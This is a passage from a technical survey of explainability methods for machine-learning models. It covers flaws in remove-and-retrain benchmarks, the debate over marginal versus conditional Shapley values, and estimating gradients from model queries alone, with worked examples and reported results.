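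*GANMEX* (2020) makes the objection more generally, describing ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset rather than those of a particular model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns a model's accuracy and not any specific prediction. Bordt and colleagues' result on their digit images is consistent with this, since scores that didn't depend on any classifier beat every explanation method on the same kind of benchmark. DiffROAR has the same weakness, which Shah and colleagues name as the main limitation of their test, and they built BlockMNIST partly for that reason.

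According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a retrained network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the deleted area. If an explanation always deletes a horse-shaped region from photographs of horses, the network can recognize the class from the hole alone. A variant called ROAD fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make the shape harder to detect. Another variant trains a substitute network on images with random pixels missing and uses it for all the comparisons, but this substitute, like a retrained network, is different from the network that needs explaining.

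In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps. On photographs of birds, they compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same area. When half of each image was deleted, retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy with scattered deletion and 28 per cent with the rectangle. The rectangle therefore scores far better as an explanation under ROAR, even though neither choice of pixels involves a model.

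They then blurred the maps of real explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This casts doubt on the two successful variants of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted scattered pixels.

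The bias may affect DiffROAR in the opposite direction. If the top-ranked pixels form a clump and the bottom-ranked ones are spread across the image, the bottom ones may keep more of the scene and so allow higher accuracy. Nobody appears to have checked how much of the negative result on CIFAR-10 this could explain. The bias could not explain the leakage on BlockMNIST, because that result involves no deletion.

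### Gradients and queries on the same models

A better solution is to explain a model trained on images with missing parts. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) adapts FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds whose training images include birds with parts missing. Removing a wing therefore produces a kind of image that the classifier has trained on. The correct score for the wing is the resulting drop in the output, and because this requires no retraining, the score describes the model being explained.

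One test used a ResNet-50 trained on images of birds reduced to white silhouettes on black, in 47 classes. Another used an MLP trained on a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In the table test, the correct score for a feature is the drop in output when its value goes down by one step.

On both tasks they compared gradient methods with query-only methods. The query-only methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE (which averages the model's outputs over many random masks) and LORE (which fits simple rules to inputs near the original). The table gives two of their measures. Overlap measures how closely the scores match the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Separation measures how well a map distinguishes relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

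| Method | Access | Birds: overlap | Birds: separation | Table: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | Weights | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.343 | 0.573 | not used |
| LORE | Queries | not used | not used | 0.784 |

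On the birds, no method came close to the correct scores. The gradient methods had slightly higher overlap, though it varied so much from image to image that the standard deviations exceeded the averages. LIME and KernelSHAP did much better on separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the patches these two methods use, which follow the edges of the silhouette and so keep the score off the background. But the low overlap of LIME and KernelSHAP shows that they gave the individual parts the wrong scores.

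The plain gradient's near-perfect 0.980 on the table is less impressive than it looks. The correct score for feature $j$ is

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

which is the gradient times a constant. The test therefore comes close to comparing the gradient with itself. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with zero, so they answer a different question and lose marks for it.

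The bird test also depends on how its answer key is made. It removes one part at a time, as occlusion does, so if either the beak or the tail were enough to identify a bird, the correct score for both would be zero. KernelSHAP had only 25 queries per image, against 1,500 for LIME, so its score on the birds may reflect the small number of queries more than the method itself.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) gave KernelSHAP more than 2,000 queries per image on ImageNet photographs. Its answer key is weaker because it shows where the object is but not what the model used. The first column below gives the pointing game score, which is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The second gives a deletion score, where lower is better.

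| Method | Pointing game | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 5.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 5.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.965 | 5.81 |

The query-only methods were much better at pointing to the object. SmoothGrad was clearly best on deletion, where the other four methods had similar scores. As with the birds, the ranking of the two families depends on the measure.

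Resolution accounts for some of this. LIME and KernelSHAP score whole patches, while gradient methods score single pixels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison across eight image models, warns that a coarse map can seem more selective than a fine one simply because its units are larger. In its timing tests, LIME took about three times as long as integrated gradients and more than 40 times as long as the plain gradient.

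## Shapley values when features are correlated

KernelSHAP only needs to query the model, but many of its queries can be unrealistic because it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. If the features are height and weight, it will sometimes combine a toddler's height with an adult's weight, and the model's output for that combination becomes part of the explanation.

This is the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee used in place of the conditional one. Let $x_S$ be the known part of the input, $\bar S$ the missing features and $X$ a random example from the data. The two rules are

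$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The marginal value function averages over values of the missing features from all examples, while the conditional one uses only examples whose known features match the input. The two are equal if the features are independent.

### Two features that are always equal

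*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary features that are always equal, so the only inputs that occur are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, each with probability one half. We want to explain the output of the model $f = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$. The output there is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

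If only $x_1$ is known, the marginal rule keeps $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ at random, which gives $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ equally often. The model outputs 1 for both, so the average is 1. If only $x_2$ is known, the inputs are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with outputs 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Two of these three inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, never occur in the data.

The only example with $x_1 = 1$ is $(1, 1)$, and the same is true for $x_2 = 1$, so under the conditional rule, knowing either feature gives an output of 1. The table also includes the model $f = x_2$, which has the same output as $f = x_1$ on all real data.

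| Known features | Marginal, $f = x_1$ | Marginal, $f = x_2$ | Conditional, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The last row averages over the two orders of adding the features. With marginal values and $f = x_1$, adding $x_1$ raises the output by 0.5 in either order, and adding $x_2$ never changes it. With conditional values, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

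Marginal values correctly show which feature each model uses, but they depend on outputs that real data do not determine. The model $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ also agrees with the other two on all real data, yet its marginal Shapley values are $(5.5, -5)$. Conditional values are the same for all three models, so they cannot show which feature a model uses. The same dilemma arises with projected gradients.

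Real features rarely match perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) lets the two features be equal with probability $p$. The conditional score of $x_2$ under $f = x_1$ is then $(p - 0.5)/2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, which falls from 0.25 when the features always match to zero when they are independent. At $p = 0.9$, the conditional scores are $(0.3, 0.2)$ for $f = x_1$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$ for $f = x_2$, so they distinguish the two models only slightly. The marginal scores don't depend on $p$.

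### Explaining the function or the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are the correct choice, not merely a convenient approximation. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may influence one another, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. They conclude that we should measure one number's effect by setting it by hand and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged.

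Setting a value differs from observing it. If we observe that $x_1 = 1$ in the example, we learn that $x_2 = 1$ as well. If we type a 1 into the first field, we learn nothing about the second. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone has set,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is the marginal value function. Janzing and colleagues therefore warned other researchers against "improving" KernelSHAP with better estimates of conditional values.

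Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* from the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model ignores get a score of zero. Shapley values guarantee this only for features that don't affect the value function $v$, and a conditional $v$ can depend on a feature that $f$ ignores. In the example, knowing $x_2$ raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1 even when $f = x_1$.

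They saw the same thing in a linear model that used ten measurements to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model gave non-zero weights to only three of the measurements, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that what matters is how the model behaves on real data. They object that marginal values can differ between two models that agree on all real data. They also argue that models such as neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, so averaging their outputs on such inputs isn't a controlled study of the model's formula either.

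Both sides appeal to fairness, but they can disagree about the same model. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's gender, $x_2$ is a job title that always matches it in the data, and a bank uses $f = x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi would object to a non-zero score for gender, because it would suggest that the model uses gender when it doesn't. Frye and colleagues would object to a score of zero, because the model treats men and women exactly as $f = x_1$ does. It matters both that the formula doesn't use gender and that its decisions differ by gender, but a single score for gender can't express both.

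Conditional values can also have a misleading sign. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a patient's risk of death as

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4 \times \text{severity} - 0.05 \times \text{treatment}$$

The feature "severity" is 1 if the patient is severely ill, and "treatment" is 1 if the patient receives intensive treatment. Half of the patients are severely ill, half receive intensive treatment, and the two features have the same value in 90 per cent of patients. The model predicts a risk of 0.45 for a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment, compared with an average of 0.275.

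| Value function | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | −0.025 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 0.065 |

The marginal score for treatment is negative because, at a given severity, the model predicts a lower risk for treated patients. The conditional score is positive because patients who receive intensive treatment are more likely to be severely ill. A doctor who read the conditional score as the effect of treatment in the model would wrongly conclude that treatment raises the predicted risk.

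Frye and colleagues use the same kind of example, with severity, treatment and mortality, to argue for the other side. They average each feature's scores for the correct labels over a whole dataset and interpret the average as that feature's contribution to the model's accuracy. In their example, the marginal average for treatment was negative, as if the feature made the model less accurate, while the conditional average was positive. They also found a large negative marginal average in a real dataset, where a network estimated the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from closely related lengths and weights. So a sign that is informative about one patient's prediction can be misleading about how useful the feature is.

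Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. Taufiq and colleagues describe a third kind of value function that accounts for how the real features influence one another. Suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the two-feature example. Setting $x_1$ to 1 then makes $x_2$ equal 1, but setting $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ unchanged. The Shapley values are then $(0.5, 0)$ for $f = x_1$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$ for $f = x_2$. Computing them requires knowing the direction of the influence, which can't be determined from the model or the correlation.

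### Explaining why a point is an outlier

Frye and colleagues compared the two rules on artificial data in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up the other 1 per cent, the first five features were readings of the opposite number.

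They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random decision trees, on each dataset, and it classified every point correctly. They then computed Shapley values for the outliers and counted an explanation as correct if the five highest scores went to the first five features. With marginal values, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate across this range.

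The marginal rule itself creates outliers. Suppose the calculation keeps one reading of 1 and takes the other 19 from an ordinary point whose readings are all close to 0. The detector may well flag the resulting point because one reading is inconsistent with the rest. The kept reading then gets credit for making the point unusual, even if it is one of the fifteen normal ones.

This is good evidence that marginal values can be a poor explanation of why a point is unusual among real points. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the detector, because the detector does respond to the artificial points in this way, and because the correct answer in the test comes from how the researchers generated the data, not from the formula the detector computes.

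A second experiment shows that conditional values closely follow the data. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from yes/no answers about ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

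They explain the agreement with a short derivation. If a model predicts the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each label $y$, its conditional value function becomes

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

which is the best possible prediction from the known features alone. It contains nothing specific to the model. This is useful to someone who wants to know which answers predict LSD use. It is less useful to someone comparing two accurate models that work differently, since both get nearly the same scores. Tests that retrain a network after deleting pixels have the same limitation.

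### Estimating conditional values

In the outlier experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data. With real data, the obvious estimate is the model's average output over the examples that match the known features, but no other example may match. If nobody else in a medical dataset has exactly the same body mass index as a patient, the average is the model's output for that patient.

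Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no two patients share a value for any feature, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model computes. The first feature in any order accounts for the whole difference from the average output and the others add nothing, so averaging over all orders makes the scores equal. A tiny amount of noise in the measurements is enough to make every value unique. The researchers could avoid the problem by also counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had to be. Some of the credit that the seven unused diabetes measurements got may therefore have come from the estimation and not from correlation.

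Frye and colleagues propose two other ways to estimate conditional values:

- The first is to learn to generate the missing features. They train a variational autoencoder on the data, with an additional encoder that receives only the known features. Its decoder produces plausible complete examples, and they average the model's output over these. They can reuse the generator for any model that takes the same data.
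- The second is to learn the value function directly. They hide random subsets of the features and train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the rest. The training penalises the squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average. They have to train a new surrogate for every model, but in their experiments it needed about ten times fewer model evaluations than the generator for equally precise estimates.

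The table shows each estimate's mean squared error when predicting the model's full output from partial inputs on held-out examples. The error can't reach zero because partial inputs don't determine the output.

| Data | Marginal rule | Generator | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
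| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug data, the lowest achievable error could be computed. It was 0.0436, and the surrogate came close to it. Comparing the surrogate with the marginal rule is less informative, because the conditional average is by definition the best predictor on this measure, and the marginal rule has a different aim.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found faults in both estimates. They trained the generator on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it also changed pixels that should have stayed fixed, altering the colour of a truck or a bird, for example. It therefore doesn't sample from the distribution that the formula requires.

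They also proved that a surrogate with the lowest possible error on its training data reproduces the simple average over matching examples, including its tendency to give every feature the same score. They demonstrated this by explaining the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ at the input $(3, -3, 10)$. The third feature is independent of the others and the model doesn't use it, so even its conditional score should be zero. But a value of 10 is so extreme that the input itself was the only close match in the data. With a surrogate based on nearest neighbours, the third feature scored higher than the average of the two features that the model uses, even with 100,000 examples. A sampling method brought the third feature's score close to zero with more than 10,000 examples.

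The proof applies to a surrogate that memorises its training data, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation may prevent memorisation. The low errors in the table are for held-out examples, where a surrogate that had only memorised its training data would do badly. However, the one near-perfect result is for ten yes/no answers, where exact matches are common, so it is weak evidence about data with many continuous features.

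Researchers are still working on how to estimate conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) divides the methods into Monte Carlo estimation, which samples the missing features, and regression, which predicts the output from the known ones. Frye and colleagues' generator belongs to the first group and their surrogate to the second. The 2026 paper uses tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. This could avoid fitting a separate model to every subset of features, as some regression methods do. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) also aims to reduce the computation.

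*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas, functions that describe how features depend on one another separately from how each feature is distributed. This allows a flexible description of each feature's distribution, but the scores are only as good as the estimated dependence.

Researchers and software partly differ in which Shapley values they use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls conditional values standard, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses them too. But the very popular software package shap mainly estimates marginal values, according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*. The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) provides conditional values. Two analysts who report "Shapley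 values" for the same model and input may therefore have computed different quantities.

Better estimation can't settle the dispute, because even when the conditional values are known exactly, as in the two-feature example, they don't show which feature the model uses.

### Weighting outputs by how common the input is

Someone could also exploit a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to make its explanations misleading. Taufiq and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately built models that get harmless-looking explanations from both gradient methods and query-only methods. This is one reason to look for a value function that still depends on the model's formula but gives little weight to unrealistic inputs.

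Yeh and colleagues propose Joint Baseline Shapley. It fills in the missing features from a fixed baseline $x'$, then multiplies the model's output by the density $p$ of the resulting input, which measures how common such inputs are:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

An input that never occurs has zero density, so the model's output for it doesn't affect the scores. In the two-feature example with baseline $(0, 0)$, the mixed inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ contribute nothing, and the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ both get the scores $(0.25, 0.25)$.

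With this formula, if two models differ by at most $\epsilon$ after multiplication by the density, their value functions also differ by at most $\epsilon$. Conditional values have no such limit, because they divide by the density of the known features, which can be tiny for an unusual input. Yeh and colleagues prove that theirs is the only value function that satisfies a list of axioms including a limit of this kind. The list also includes a modified dummy axiom, which requires a value of zero only for features that affect neither the model's output nor the density.

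They estimate the density by training a classifier to distinguish real inputs from mixed ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $r$ of being real, the input's estimated density is proportional to $r/(1 - r)$. For photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate. Computing the Shapley values took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method.

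They then deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how fast two quantities fell. The table gives the area under each curve, where lower is better. Baseline Shapley is the same method without the density.

| Method | Output × density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional, with surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

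Joint Baseline Shapley was best at finding pixels that affect the product of output and density, but plain Baseline Shapley was better at finding those that affect the output, which is what most people want to explain.

Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which this difference is extreme. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and let the model be $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. It ignores $x_2$ completely. But multiplying by the density gives

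$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

which doesn't depend on $x_1$. A higher $x_1^2$ raises the output by exactly the factor by which it lowers the density. Joint Baseline Shapley therefore gives $x_1$ a score of zero and all the credit to $x_2$. The same is true of the version that averages over random baselines, which Taufiq and colleagues tested on 500 points.

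In the example as stated, the average of $f$ is infinite, so the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is undefined. Restricting both features to a finite range fixes this flaw without affecting the argument. The objection is serious because the features are independent, so there was no correlation problem to solve.

### Discarding unrealistic combinations

Taufiq and colleagues propose an alternative called ManifoldShap, which uses the density only to decide which inputs count as realistic.

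1. Choose a region $Z$ of realistic inputs, for example the densest region that contains 99.9 per cent of the data.
2. Fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones, as KernelSHAP does.
3. Discard every combination that falls outside $Z$.
4. Average the model's output over the rest.

In symbols, when setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big]$$

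ManifoldShap removes the combinations outside $Z$ and otherwise keeps the marginal weights, whereas the conditional rule gives more weight to missing values that are likely given the known ones.

One test used the model $f = x_1$ and two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. The conditional scores are $x_1 - 0.425x_2$ for the first feature and $0.425x_2$ for the second. At the input $(1, 1.5)$ they are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the feature that the model doesn't use gets the higher score. This happened for more than 30 per cent of 500 test points with conditional values, about 20 per cent with the random-baseline version of Joint Baseline Shapley, 4 per cent with ManifoldShap and none with marginal values.

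They then changed the model by adding $5x_2$ to its output outside $Z$, which affected almost no real data. With marginal values, $x_2$ now got the higher score for more than half of the points. With ManifoldShap it did so for about 10 per cent, the lowest share of the four methods.

Taufiq and colleagues measured success by closeness to the marginal values of the original model. This presupposes that a feature the model ignores should get zero, which is the point in dispute. Two of them, Minorics and Blöbaum, also worked on the paper that defends marginal values. The test does establish that ManifoldShap can stay close to marginal values while depending much less on the model's behaviour outside the data.

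ManifoldShap loses this advantage when realistic inputs form a thin set. In the two-feature example, $Z$ contains only $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. If $x_2 = 1$ is known, ManifoldShap discards $(0, 1)$ and keeps $(1, 1)$, as the conditional rule does. Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap and conditional values also behaved very similarly for normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99.

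With weaker correlation, the scores can depend heavily on the choice of $Z$. The table gives the scores for $f = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, first when the two features always match and then when they match 90 per cent of the time. In the second case, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each occur 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Always equal | Equal 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
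| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Joint Baseline, baseline (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.2) |
| ManifoldShap, $Z$ holds 99% of the data | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| ManifoldShap, $Z$ holds 90% of the data | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The credit that ManifoldShap gives to $x_2$, which the model ignores, depends on what percentage of the data the user requires $Z$ to contain. At 99 per cent, $Z$ must include the mismatched inputs, so ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores and $x_2$ gets no credit. At 90 per cent, $Z$ can leave those inputs out, so the scores are the same as if the features always matched, and $x_2$ gets half of the credit.

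## Recovering gradients from queries alone

Gradient methods and query-only methods often score the same prediction differently. This may be because derivatives contain information that queries can't supply, or because most query-only methods make large changes to the input, such as greying out a patch, and so don't measure sensitivity to small changes. If an investigator can reconstruct a gradient map by querying the model, then queries can supply the same information as derivatives, and access to derivatives only saves work.

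### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to estimate a derivative is to take a small step and divide the change in output by the size of the step. For feature $i$ and a step of size $h$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 1$, a step of 0.1 gives $(1.21 - 1)/0.1 = 2.1$, while the true derivative is 2. The error comes from curvature and shrinks in proportion to $h$. Stepping both ways gives $(1.21 - 0.81)/0.2$, which is exactly 2.

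A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. One-sided differences need one query per input and one for the unaltered image, for a total of 150,529. Two-sided differences need 301,056. Someone with access to the network can compute all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

The step can't be arbitrarily small either, because a service may round its outputs. Suppose it reports probabilities to four decimal places and the true derivative is 0.01. A step of 0.001 then changes the probability by 0.00001, which usually disappears in the rounding. A larger step avoids this but brings back the error from curvature.

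### Changing every input at once

Instead of testing the inputs one by one, an investigator can add random noise to all of them and see which inputs the output moves with. Let $u$ be a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the average of $f(x + \sigma u)$, which is a blurred version of the model. To find its gradient, write the average as an integral over the noisy input $z = x + \sigma u$:

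$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\, p(z - x)\, dz$$

Here $p$ is the density of the noise. The original input $x$ now appears only inside $p$, which has a known formula, so we can differentiate without knowing anything about $f$. The derivative of $p(z - x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p(z - x)$ times $(z - x)/\sigma^2$, and $(z - x)/\sigma^2$ equals $u/\sigma$. Therefore

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma u)\, u\big]$$

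Computing the right side of the equation requires only the model's outputs. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the equation that also covers other kinds of noise, and show that the result approaches the gradient of $f$ itself as the noise shrinks.

Subtracting $f(x)$ from every output removes a lot of noise from the estimate. It doesn't change the average, because $u$ averages to zero. Without the subtraction, for a model that always outputs 0.9 and with $\sigma = 0.1$, each product is 9 times a random number. After 10,000 queries the estimate is still typically off by 0.09, although the true derivative is zero. With the subtraction, every product is zero.

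### How many queries it takes

A linear function shows how the cost grows. Let all $d$ weights equal $c$. For one random sample, the estimate of the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is

$$c\, u_i\, (u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_d)$$

Its average is $c$, as it should be, since only the term $u_i^2$ has a non-zero average. But the other $d - 1$ terms add noise. The average of the square is $c^2(3 + d - 1)$, because $u_i^4$ averages 3 and each $u_i^2 u_k^2$ averages 1. Subtracting $c^2$ leaves a variance of $c^2(d + 1)$, so with $n$ samples the typical relative error is

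$$\sqrt{\frac{d + 1}{n}}$$

Reducing the error to 10 per cent per input therefore takes $100(d + 1)$ samples, or 15,052,900 for the photograph. At 100 queries a second this takes about 42 hours, compared with 25 minutes for one-sided differences, which are exact for a linear function.

Equal weights are the hardest case. If a single input carries all the weight, 200 samples estimate its derivative to within 10 per cent. Averaging the samples is also inefficient. If the model is linear, fitting a linear function to them by least squares recovers all the weights exactly after $d + 1$ queries. Without further assumptions, this is the minimum, because each query returns one number and there are $d$ weights and an intercept to find.

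One such assumption might be that neighbouring pixels matter equally. If we divide the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and change all the numbers in each patch together, the problem has only 196 inputs.

| Method | 150,528 separate inputs | 196 patches |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences | 150,529 | 197 |
| Two-sided differences | 301,056 | 392 |
| Random noise, 10% error | 15,052,900 | 19,700 |

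Each patch score is the sum of 768 derivatives, and it measures how the output changes when the whole patch gets brighter. If the classifier responds to fine stripes, half of those derivatives may be 0.1 and the other half −0.1. These cancel, so the patch scores zero even though the classifier is sensitive to every pixel in it.

Gradients are harder to estimate for real networks than for linear functions. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with true gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a linear function with 150,528 inputs, the variance above implies a similarity of about $\sqrt{n/(n + d + 1)}$, or 25 per cent with 10,000 samples and 63 per cent with 100,000. Zhang and colleagues measured 11.4 and 20.5 per cent. Their formula doesn't subtract $f(x)$, which may account for part of the difference, and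 curvature probably accounts for some of the rest.

They did better by adding noise to one random rectangular block of the image at a time. Blocks a tenth the size of the image raised the similarity to 38.5 per cent. However, their proof that blocks reduce the error assumes that each pixel gets noise equally often with both methods. If a block covers a tenth of the pixels, the block method needs ten times as many queries to meet that condition. For the linear function, blocks barely reduce the error at a fixed number of queries.

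A similarity of 38.5 per cent means that only about 15 per cent of the estimate's squared length lies along the true gradient. Yet when Zhang and colleagues tested four gradient methods on four image models by deleting and inserting pixels, estimated gradients beat true ones in all 32 comparisons. They suggest that the noise smooths the gradient and so captures more robust features. That may be right, but it also means these scores are a poor measure of how well the queries recovered the gradient.

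A rough gradient estimate can still be useful for attacking a model. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to attack Google's image-recognition service, using at most 10,000 queries per image and seeing only the labels it returned. With the largest image changes they allowed, they fooled the service on 41 of 50 images, compared with 32 for the best competing method. An attacker needs only one direction that strongly changes the model's output, whereas an explanation has to get the individual pixels right.

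### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

The noise formula estimates the gradient of the blurred model $f_\sigma$ from outputs, and SmoothGrad estimates the same gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) that a variant of LIME also converges to this gradient.

They call the variant C-LIME, for continuous LIME. It differs from ordinary LIME in several ways. It adds normally distributed noise to continuous features instead of switching patches or words off. All samples get the same weight, since the noise already keeps most of them near the original. And it fits an ordinary linear function, with no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. If SmoothGrad uses the same noise, then with unlimited samples both methods give

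$$\Sigma^{-1}\, \operatorname{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

where $a$ is the noisy input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. For C-LIME this is the textbook formula for regression slopes. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions that is closely related to the derivation above.

SmoothGrad and a fitted line agree on the function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, with noise of standard deviation 1, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. A line fitted to the outputs at the noisy copies also has a slope of 0.16.

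Agarwal and colleagues state the result for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad gives zero. A line fitted to query results still picks up the jumps, so queries are more informative than derivatives in this case. If the function jumps from 0 to 1 at the input being explained, the fitted line's slope is $0.4/\sigma$.

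The two methods converge at different rates. To come within $\epsilon$ of the limit with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough for SmoothGrad to use

$$n \ge C \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

noisy copies, where $G$ is the largest size of the gradient and $C$ is a constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, the bound is

$$n \ge C\, \frac{d \ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

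The C-LIME bound has an extra factor of $d$, which makes a large difference when there are many features. With $\delta = 0.01$ and everything else fixed, going from 10 features to 150,528 multiplies the SmoothGrad bound by 2.4 and the C-LIME bound by about 36,000. Fewer samples than these bounds require might be enough, but the pattern makes sense because each gradient provides $d$ numbers and each query provides one.

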